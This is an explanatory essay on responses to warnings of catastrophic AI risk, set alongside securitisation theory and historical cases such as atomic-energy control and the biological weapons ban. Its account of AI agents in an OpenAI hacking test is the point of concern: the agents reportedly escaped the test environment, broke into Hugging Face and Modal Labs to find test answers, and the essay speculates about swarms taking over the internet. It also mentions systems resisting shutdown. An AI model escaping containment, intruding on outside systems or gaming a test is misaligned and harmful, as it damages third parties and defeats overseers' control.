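# How the public, politicians and industry have responded to warnings of catastrophic AI risk

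## The warnings and the responses they met

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company heads and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Reactions from governments, voters, companies and other scientists have ranged from alarm to mockery. People still disagree about whether the warnings are right, including those who know the technology well.

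Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. Philosophers define existential risk in slightly different ways. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows Toby Ord, who counts extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only humans.

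The warnings claim that people may build systems more capable than themselves, and that such systems might act against human interests or some people might use them to harm others on a vast scale. The novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity in 1863, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener took up the worry in 1950 and 1960 respectively. Its modern form, as Kasirzadeh sets it out, rests largely on two theses of Bostrom's. One is that a system's intelligence does not fix its goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything. The other is that most goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources or preventing anyone from switching the system off. A system with the harmless-looking goal of making paperclips might then remove the people in its way, without any malice. Neither thesis includes a probability, which is one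 reason experts can accept the argument and still disagree widely about the danger. The risk of misuse does not depend on these theses, since a perfectly obedient system would help someone who wanted to release a pathogen.

Most accounts of AI catastrophe end in one sudden event. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms (mass disinformation, cyberattacks, the erosion of trust in institutions) could instead add up until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which nobody recovers. This makes the response to warnings harder to measure, because counting only preparations against a sudden takeover would leave out work on cyber security or disinformation that, on Kasirzadeh's view, is also relevant to catastrophic risk.

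### From a pause to "pacing"

The first warning of the period to go viral was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter and later founded his own AI company.

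On 30 May 2023 a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building AI systems, also signed. The statement made no demands, and several signatories continued training models after signing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion the same day that the statement was a marketing ploy.

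The Future of Life Institute released another statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. By August 2026 about 134,000 people had signed. The range of signatories was new. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was not calling for a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to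 require adequate safety measures.

Until the summer of 2026, the warnings were mostly about hypothetical systems. That July, AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, with both set to refuse fewer requests. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* adds that the intrusion lasted four days and that the models also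 targeted another company, Modal Labs. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at his own company.

AI researchers disagree about what the break-in proves. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a comparable but more skilled swarm of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Both views fit the facts, because an insecure test environment is an engineering failure regardless of how dangerous the agents that escaped it are.

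Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 names on one copy of the page. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but left open whether those tools should be used. They appealed to the government because, they said, competition puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories were less united than their number suggests. The Decoder, drawing on their comments, noted that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but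 signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 24.1 million views two days later, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it. Evan Hubinger, still a scientist at Anthropic, backed him and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Members of Congress from both parties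 called for action, but the Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), published the same week.

Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed that month and gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing share of the work of developing AI (recursive self-improvement). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees, then that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and finally that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Though he did not dismiss the risk, Amodei thought the 2023 pause, the best-known proposal of that year, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much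 about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

More appeals soon followed, including a letter in which more than 100 experts asked for independent oversight of the top companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). World leaders raised the issue at the United Nations in late September, and a group of heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". At the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' words but asked for practical solutions, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a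 register of serious incidents. They wanted the most advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, but still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

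The requests differ considerably: a six-month pause, recognition of the risk as a global priority, a conditional ban, a way to slow or stop development, and a register of incidents. A politician who "accepts the warnings" may have accepted only one of these.

### How divided the experts are

Signatures are a poor guide to what experts as a group believe, because those who disagree do not sign. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to ask more widely. It reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent when the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even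 though the narrower event cannot be more probable. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

These figures measure opinion, and the effect of the wording suggests that many of the opinions were not very firm. The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so "5 per cent" is an estimate of existential risk, not of the chance that everyone dies. Most of the invited researchers did not reply, and those who did had not seen the agents of 2026. The survey does establish that in 2023 the typical view in the field was neither confidence in doom nor flat dismissal. Hubinger's personal estimate of "more than 10 per cent" falls within the range that many of his colleagues gave, but it is a stronger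 claim than theirs because he applied it to a single decade and to the death of all humans.

### Sorting the responses

Acceptance means that a person or institution treats the claim as credible and speaks or acts on it, as OpenAI did when it told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development. Reasoned dissent gives reasons to think the risk is small, remote or badly described, as in LeCun's point about engineering failures. Ridicule makes the claim or whoever makes it look silly without addressing the reasons behind the claim. Hostility means attacking the motives of the people who warn, or organising against them. Apathy means giving the issue low priority or doing little about it. Absorption into routine policy means that officials take up the concern and hand it to ordinary rules and agencies. In October 2026, for example, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief,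 told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

Real statements often fit more than one of these categories. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The complaint about evidence is an argument, but the label isn't, and Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was using it as a slur to lower the standing of anyone more worried than himself. By September, Amodei noted that critics had accused his own company of "doomerism" too. It seems best to classify individual statements rather than speakers, and to allow that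 one sentence may contain both an argument and an insult.

The word "backlash" is used in two nearly opposite senses. When Amodei wrote in January that a backlash had been inevitable, he meant ridicule, hostility or organised opposition aimed at those who warn of catastrophe. Two months later Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced a declaration of principles "amid a rising backlash", meaning public or political opposition to AI, its companies or its data centres. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* describes both. Labour unions, churches, progressives and Bannon joined in the declaration against what they saw as reckless deployment, while figures in Silicon Valley and the White House were deriding its coordinator, the Future of Life Institute, as a source of doomerism that would slow innovation and hand the AI race to China.

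Anger at AI and concern about extinction can easily move in opposite directions. A voter who resents a data centre or fears for a job may distrust the warnings as a result and see talk of extinction as more company hype. Other people are both angry at AI and worried about extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence statement, but his comment on it was about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, so counting him as alarmed by extinction would be a guess. It would also be a guess to infer that alarm from a poll or protest that shows only dislike of AI.

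### Whether apathy is a failure

To call a weak response "apathy" in the tone of a reproach, or to speak of society's "failure" to act, is already to have decided that the risk deserves more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI that make the point concrete. On the "mirage" view the technology is overhyped, and the dangers lie in fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. On the "normal technology" view AI resembles steam or electricity, powerful but manageable, and calls for serious planning and adaptation. Only on the "autonomous power" view does loss of control over superhuman systems become a central concern. Now suppose that a parliament hears an extinction warning and goes back to debating consumer fraud. An adherent of the mirage view would call this good judgement; someone who expects autonomous power would call it negligence.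 The parliament has done the same thing in both cases. (The Future of Life Institute paid for this study, though the Federation attributes the views in it to its own authors.)

It is safer to use "apathy" only for what can be observed, which is low priority or little action on a risk, including one that people say worries them. Whether people should have done more is a separate question that depends on the probability of the risk, which researchers dispute. The same caution applies to acceptance, since a government that adopts emergency powers after a warning may be acting wisely or responding to a false alarm. Scholars of international relations study such exceptional measures as part of securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival.

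### What the evidence measures

Surveys can record the stated opinions of a whole population, but an answer commits the respondent to nothing, and someone may truthfully report being worried about AI and then rank it below a dozen other problems when voting. In an experiment, researchers show a message to some people and not to others, then compare their answers. This is the best way to learn whether the message caused a change, but researchers usually measure that change only minutes later, in people they paid to read the message.

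Actions that demand more of people, such as spending money, voting, passing laws, delaying a product or resigning, are a harder test of commitment than signing a statement. Coxon gave up his job, and Anthropic agreed to let outsiders watch it work, whereas a member of the public who signed the superintelligence statement spent about a minute. Sacrifice makes a commitment more believable, but it does not reveal the motive. A company may slow down because it fears a catastrophe or a lawsuit, or because it hopes regulators will bind its competitors, and legislators may vote for a safety law mainly because their constituents dislike data centres.

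## How an issue becomes a security matter, and how the attempt fails

Governments deal with most problems through ordinary politics, in which parties disagree, legislators vote and courts check what ministers have done. Occasionally a government declares that a problem threatens survival and acts outside those limits, for instance by closing a border overnight or detaining people without trial. Securitisation theory describes how an issue moves from ordinary debate to emergency action. According to Balzacq's *Securitization Theory* (2011), the Danish scholar Ole Wæver borrowed the word from banking in 1989. Wæver and Barry Buzan became the core of what other scholars call the Copenhagen School. E-IR's *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* lists migration, organised crime, HIV/AIDS and the European Union's borders among the issues to which researchers have since applied their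 idea.

### From a claim to an emergency

*Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, gave the theory its standard form. Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new epidemic will destroy the country unless the government seals the borders tonight. The minister is the securitising actor, the country is the referent object (the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake), and the warning is a securitising move. Parliament is the audience, and it may dismiss the warning, ask for more evidence or agree. Unless it agrees, the epidemic remains an ordinary political issue, open to public argument. If it does, the minister gains permission to break rules that would normally bind the government, and sealing the borders is the exceptional measure. The issue has then moved "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase that Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes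 from the theory's founders.

To make an issue a security matter, a claim has to concern survival, because survival takes priority over everything else. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) takes this logic from war. A state that loses its sovereignty can no longer settle any other question, so threats to sovereignty come first. Wæver thought economic, political or environmental threats could have the same structure as military ones if they too could overturn the political order.

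Wæver also treated talk of security as a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that does something instead of describing something, such as making a bet or naming a ship. On this view, an official who calls a development a security matter is claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". A bet cannot be true or false, but it fails if nobody takes it. Similarly, a securitising move can succeed when the danger is imaginary and fail when it is real, so evidence that a society securitised something does not show whether it was dangerous.

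*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes three conditions that Buzan and his co-authors said help a speaker turn an issue into a security matter. The speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security by presenting a threat to survival that requires urgent action. The speaker also needs authority with the audience. Finally, some features of the alleged threat may make the claim easier or harder to accept. Stritzel objects that this last condition brings objective danger back into a theory that had set it aside. Wæver later explained that he meant features that people have historically associated with danger. On that reading, tanks at a border help a claim because people know what tanks have done before. A claim about an unprecedented danger would then seem to start at a disadvantage, however serious the danger is.

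What counts as a credible threat also varies with time and place. *Failed Securitization* (Ruzicka, 2019) gives the example of Salem, Massachusetts, where accusing a neighbour of witchcraft would have radically different results today than at the end of the seventeenth century, even in the same words.

### Audiences, context and routine

The audience is probably the weakest part of the original account. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which leaves an audience little to do. Three years later he and his co-authors made the audience's acceptance essential. Stritzel points out that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters, what follows if there are several, or when an audience counts as persuaded. A dictator may need nobody's consent, and silence under a dictatorship can easily look like agreement. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*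 (2024), adds that the people who give moral support may not be the ones who can grant powers. The leader of a social movement may convince thousands that an issue threatens survival and still not change its official status.

Stritzel's remedy was to examine the message about a threat together with the stories and beliefs it draws on and the power of the speaker's position. His example is organised crime in the United States, which officials built up into a major national threat between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. They could draw on memories of Prohibition, Hollywood's gangsters and a religious suspicion of big cities as immoral. For much of that time the main securitising actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, worked in the background by influencing the information others received, so anyone studying only public speeches would have missed its role.

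Balzacq distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the "philosophical" version, saying the right words in the right circumstances is enough to make an issue a security matter, much as saying vows is enough to marry a couple. In the "sociological" version, which he prefers, an actor tries to persuade a particular audience with metaphors, images, emotions and sometimes lies, and researchers have to find out case by case who that audience is. He also argues that many security problems develop with hardly any speech-making, out of practices whose users never meant to create one.

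Didier Bigo has studied such practices among security professionals in Europe. As Vuori summarises it, professionals can link separate issues in a "security continuum", so that unease about terrorism spreads to migration even if no one has argued that migrants are terrorists. A database that holds both terrorism suspects and asylum seekers might have this effect. If Bigo is right, an issue can become a security matter without an announcement or a vote, and there may be no moment of acceptance for researchers to find.

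Other scholars have questioned whether security has to involve emergency. Stritzel notes that, according to scholars of risk, officials deal with many threats well below the level of an emergency. Olaf Corry, writing about climate politics in 2012, called the alternative "riskification". A securitising actor points to a threat that will cause harm and demands a defence against it, while someone who riskifies an issue points to the conditions that make harm possible and proposes lasting precautions, with no enemy and no emergency. A town can respond to a flood warning by calling in soldiers with sandbags, or it can stop building on the flood plain. This difference matters when judging whether an attempt has failed, because a government that answers a grave warning with inspections and reporting rules may have rejected the claim of an emergency while taking the danger seriously.

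### Claims on behalf of humanity

In 1995 Wæver argued that national security had a literature and established practices, but that international security did not exist as a concept. The Copenhagen School therefore expected most securitisation to occur among states and similar groups, which readily see one another as threats. Claims of a threat to the whole world were less likely to succeed because it was hard to find an audience for them.

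Buzan and Wæver reconsidered their earlier view in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Macrosecuritisation is securitisation in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilisation, an international order or, in the extreme case, humanity. Vuori lists their four proposed examples as the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "Global War on Terror". Buzan and Wæver compared cases by the size of the referent object, how much of political life the threat covered, and how widely the relevant audiences accepted it. They conceded that none of these is strictly measurable.

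Vuori sorts the underlying claims by why they are supposed to apply to everyone. Some rest on an ideology that promises the best life for all, others on the supposed superiority of one group, and others on the need to protect an international order. A claim of physical danger to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, needs no ideology. It offers governments less to gain, however, even though it might seem the easiest to accept. The Cold War and the war on terror each had an opponent, and a state could join either to pursue its own quarrels. China, for example, treated unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism until September 2001, when it took up the war on terror and began treating the unrest as terrorism.

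Even a very powerful state cannot impose such a frame wherever it likes. During the Cold War, anti-communism fit easily into Indonesian ideas about "bad elements" that endangered social order. The war on terror did not catch on there in the same way, although its advocates also appealed to local traditions.

Vuori identifies two further obstacles to claims on behalf of humanity. First, most legal systems provide for a national emergency, and declaring one usually gives officials new powers, but there is usually no specific legislation for a global emergency. Second, a state can often meet a national threat alone or with allies, and becomes stronger in the process, whereas a global threat may require states to cooperate and even give up some sovereignty, as advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons have proposed. A head of government who takes a global danger seriously therefore still has reasons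 to describe it as a national one. Nathan Sears examines this problem in his historical study of the great powers.

### Ways to fail

Scholars know far more about successful securitisation than about failure. Ruzicka found that the literature dealt almost exclusively with successes, a preference Buzan and his co-authors had stated openly in 1998. Researchers who study only successes can't tell what caused them, because the same factors may have been present in failures that nobody studied. They may also overestimate the power of security language. Most securitising moves may fail, but nobody has the systematic data to tell.

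The word "failure" is ambiguous because, as Salter observes, the Copenhagen School regards every successful securitising move as a failure of normal politics. Here, failure means only that the move did not achieve what a securitising actor would want. This can happen in at least four ways.

An attempt may fail because the people making it lack standing. Kristian Åtland and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard studied an incident between Norway and Russia involving the trawler *Elektron*. According to Ruzicka, they concluded that attempts to securitise it failed because the speakers lacked "social capital". Lene Hansen, whose criticism Ruzicka also discusses, pointed out that some people stay silent because voicing their fears would put them in greater danger. A theory that starts from speech therefore misses their insecurity.

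An audience may also reject a warning because it distrusts the speaker. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, many Liberians were so estranged from their government that they assumed its warnings were lies, despite its legal authority. Opponents may also argue, according to Ruzicka, that the issue has nothing to do with security, that the real threat lies elsewhere, or that other threats have a better claim on limited resources. Or they may simply dismiss the speaker as ignorant, idealistic or incompetent.

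Scholars disagree about whether an attempt has failed when the audience accepts that an issue is a security threat but no exceptional measures follow. Buzan and Wæver's definition, which Stritzel quotes, requires only a shared understanding that would "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures", so acceptance is enough even if nobody acts on it. Vuori notes that others require the measures themselves. A government can also take drastic action without first persuading anyone that survival is at stake. It seems better to record acceptance and action separately than to combine them in a single verdict.

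Finally, people may accept that a danger threatens their nation but reject or ignore the claim that it threatens humanity. Ruzicka cites Barack Obama, who called for the abolition of nuclear weapons because they endanger life on the planet, but also oversaw a massive upgrade of the American arsenal as a necessary security policy. Ruzicka takes this to show that some things resist securitisation. It would be more natural to say that nuclear weapons were already a security matter with the nation as referent object, and that macrosecuritisation failed because the nation's security took priority over humanity's.

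### A test, and a climate emergency

These outcomes can be turned into four questions about any warning.

1. Did someone with standing in the eyes of the audience publicly claim a threat to survival? The evidence would be a speech or formal statement that names what might be lost and demands urgent action.
2. Did the audience able to grant the necessary powers accept the claim? Votes, budgets and allied declarations that adopt the claim count in favour. Defeated motions, open non-compliance and rival claims about the "real" threat count against.
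3. Did anyone take exceptional measures? Floyd offers a workable boundary, at least for democracies: a measure that existing, non-emergency legislation already allows is not exceptional.
4. Whose survival did the response protect? Shared controls and limits that states accept on their own conduct suggest humanity. Secrecy, stockpiles and efforts to outdo a rival suggest the nation.

One example is the climate emergency that the British House of Commons declared on 1 May 2019. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, moved the motion after weeks of street protests, and it cited findings of the United Nations' climate panel. The claim clearly came from people with standing, and the House officially accepted it. But the motion passed without a formal vote, so there is no record of which members believed there was an emergency and which merely chose not to object.

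None of the measures that followed was exceptional by Floyd's criterion. In June Parliament raised the country's target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. That was a large commitment, but ministers made the change by order under an ordinary law, the Climate Change Act 2008. The target bound only one country, but most of the benefit of lower British emissions goes to people elsewhere, so the response does not seem to have protected only Britain's survival.

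The result is acceptance in words without exceptional measures. Vuori reports that international declarations of a climate emergency similarly recognise a threat and stress its seriousness but do not automatically empower officials. Ruzicka puts climate change among the issues on which securitising moves "have been failing for decades". The British motion would count as a failure if its sponsors wanted emergency powers, but it came close to complete success as riskification, since it asked for net zero before 2050 and Parliament legislated for net zero by 2050.

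The example also shows that the test is weakest at judging acceptance. Two careful researchers could disagree about whether an unopposed motion counts, and an opinion poll would not settle the matter because the public is a different audience from the House. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, complains that securitisation theory describes a process but falls well short of a fully specified causal theory. The four questions share that limitation, so researchers can use them to identify where a move stopped but must still investigate why.

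### Whether securitising an issue is desirable

Wæver had a political purpose in studying how issues become security matters. He argued that those in power can take control of an issue by labelling it a security matter, and can easily do so for their own ends. Treating environmental damage as a security problem brings to mind threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which in his words "is not always an improvement". Vuori sums up the recommendation as "less security, more politics", meaning that people should debate issues such as the environment and religion on their own terms, without the priority and urgency that cut debate short. Moving an issue out of emergency and back into ordinary bargaining is called desecuritisation, and the Copenhagen School generally prefers it in the long run.

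The war on terror gives this view some support. Vuori describes it as a very successful securitisation, which allies, competitors and even enemies of the United States adopted. The policies that followed were much less successful. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq exposed the limits of American power, and revelations about torture and surveillance damaged the country's reputation even among its allies. The case shows that emergency measures can fail even when people accept that there is an emergency, though one case cannot show that securitisation usually ends badly.

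Critics think Wæver's preference for desecuritisation is too general. According to Vuori, Floyd objects that desecuritisation is not necessarily morally better than securitisation. In her work on "just securitisation", she proposes judging each case by criteria that resemble those for a just war, including whether the threat is real, whether the referent object deserves protection and whether the response is appropriate to the threat. Ken Booth, another critic, wants security to mean the emancipation of people, and denies that only elites can bring it about. Taking an issue off the security agenda also does not always open it to debate. One form of desecuritisation that Hansen lists is "silencing", in which potentially insecure people lose their place in politics altogether.

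Wæver distinguishes security, in which people face a threat and have measures against it, from insecurity, in which they face a threat and have no reliable measures. He prefers a situation with no threat to defend against, but he does not recommend leaving threats unanswered. His preference is easy to share when ordinary politics can remove the danger in time. When it cannot, keeping the debate open may do more harm than closing it, and Floyd's position becomes more attractive. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it would arrive and whether emergency powers would reduce it. Those are questions for epidemiologists, climate scientists or engineers, and securitisation theory offers no way to answer them.

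## Earlier threats to all of humanity and how great powers treated them

People have warned of dangers to all of humanity since at least 1945, so there is a historical record of how powerful states respond. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied that record. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that the usual frameworks for security policy were poorly suited to dangers of human origin. National security is meant to protect states and human security to protect individuals, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague could leave neither to protect. He thought the national framework could even make such threats worse, and proposed one for protecting humankind as a whole. He used "existential threat" for dangers ranging from the collapse of civilisation to extinction, a broader definition than Ord's or Bostrom's.

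In his doctoral thesis, dated 2023, Sears turned from what states should do to what they had done. He tried to explain why the great powers have agreed that some issues threaten everyone's existence and need extraordinary action, but not others, a puzzle Belfield (2023) calls excellent in *Nathan Sears*. Sears presented a paper on the same puzzle the day before he died, according to the tribute *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*. He died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, six days before the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in AI development.

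### Ten attempts

The thesis examines ten attempts to have an issue treated as a security threat to all of humanity, which it calls macrosecuritisation, and studies three of them at length. Sears counts four as at least partial successes: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, protecting the ozone layer, and warning of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The six failures concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later climate emergency campaign, biodiversity loss, and AI.

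In the attempts Sears studied, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue described it as an existential threat to humanity and offered extraordinary action as a way to survive. He counts an attempt as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. This definition explains much about how he chose and judged the cases. The great powers matter most, and for Sears these were the United States, Russia and China because they had the means to destroy humanity. In his account, attempts fail when the great powers don't agree that the threat is real and takes precedence over their other concerns.

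Sears thought that consensus usually fails because two views of security compete. One is that a technology endangers everyone, so states should accept shared limits and perhaps give up some sovereignty. The other is that the danger lies in a rival getting the technology first, so the nation needs secrecy, weapons and a lead. A government cannot easily act on both. If it starts to compete, its rivals see evidence that they were right to fear it and compete harder, which makes the second view more convincing to everyone.

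According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), Sears defended his thesis in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His verdict on AI therefore predates the open letters, the resignations and the Hugging Face break-in, and is not evidence of how people responded to them.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

Some of the scientists who helped build the atomic bomb were among the first to argue for sharing control of it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the weapon, but both refused. Rendall recounts in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* that after Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even for world government. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations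 commission to recommend ways of eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. The Soviet Union agreed to it in December, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946 with its first resolution.

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, leaving only the safer activities to individual countries. They thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb. Under the plan, if a government seized a plant, everyone else would know what it was doing and have time to react.

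President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch added a requirement that violators be punished, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses these words as an epigraph. The speech was a very clear securitising move, because Baruch spoke for the strongest state in the world, said that humanity's survival was at stake, and asked governments to give up control of an entire industry.

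The talks broke down over which side would make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new authority was working. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, and leave the system of control until later. His proposal also kept the veto. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to outsiders while its rival was still armed, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm while a closed country might be building a bomb in secret.

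Meanwhile, both governments were preparing for failure. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

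Ten governments voted for the plan, and the scientists had persuaded a good part of educated opinion, but the plan depended on Truman and Stalin, who alone could give up what it required. According to Rendall, Truman was "only half persuaded", and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. The two nations did take exceptional measures, in the form of secrecy laws and crash programmes, but they did so to protect themselves.

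This fits Sears's explanation well, but distrust alone might have produced the same result. Even if both leaders had sincerely believed that the bomb endangered humanity, each would still have had good reason not to disarm or open his country first, since the other might cheat. On that reading, the national story resulted from distrust, and the leaders needed a safe way to check on each other rather than a better argument about humanity. The talks of 1946 cannot settle which explanation is right, because the leaders lacked both the conviction and the means of checking.

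### The ban on biological weapons

Sears counts the ban on biological weapons as a success. President Richard Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969, and by 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on a convention that outlawed the entire class of weapons. The convention went further than any agreement the powers had reached on atomic bombs.

One reason is probably that they had less to lose. American officials saw little military use for germs in a country that already had nuclear weapons. The convention also had no inspectors, so nobody had to open a laboratory to foreigners, and the question of inspection, which had ruined the talks of 1946, hardly arose. But the lack of inspectors also made cheating easier. Belfield points out that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one whose capacity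 came close to that of nuclear weapons. He asks whether the convention should count as a success. That is doubtful by Sears's own standard, which requires a response sufficient to reduce or neutralise the danger, because the powers agreed that the weapons were unacceptable but the Soviet Union went on making them.

The protection of the ozone layer is a more convincing success. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying it. Substitutes were being developed, and no country's military power depended on the old chemicals.

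Belfield also suggests a success that Sears left out, the superpowers' limits on defences against ballistic missiles. These limits don't fit easily with a theory in which national and human security compete. Each superpower relied on being able to retaliate after an attack, which a good missile defence on the other side would have threatened. Limiting defences was therefore in each country's interest as well as humanity's, at least for anyone who believed in deterrence. Similarly, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons allowed five states to keep their bombs while others promised never to build any, so the great powers could protect both humanity and their own advantage. These cases suggest that great powers act on a threat to humanity when they give up little by doing so. Sears could accept that, but the competing stories would then matter less than the interests behind them.

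### Rival explanations

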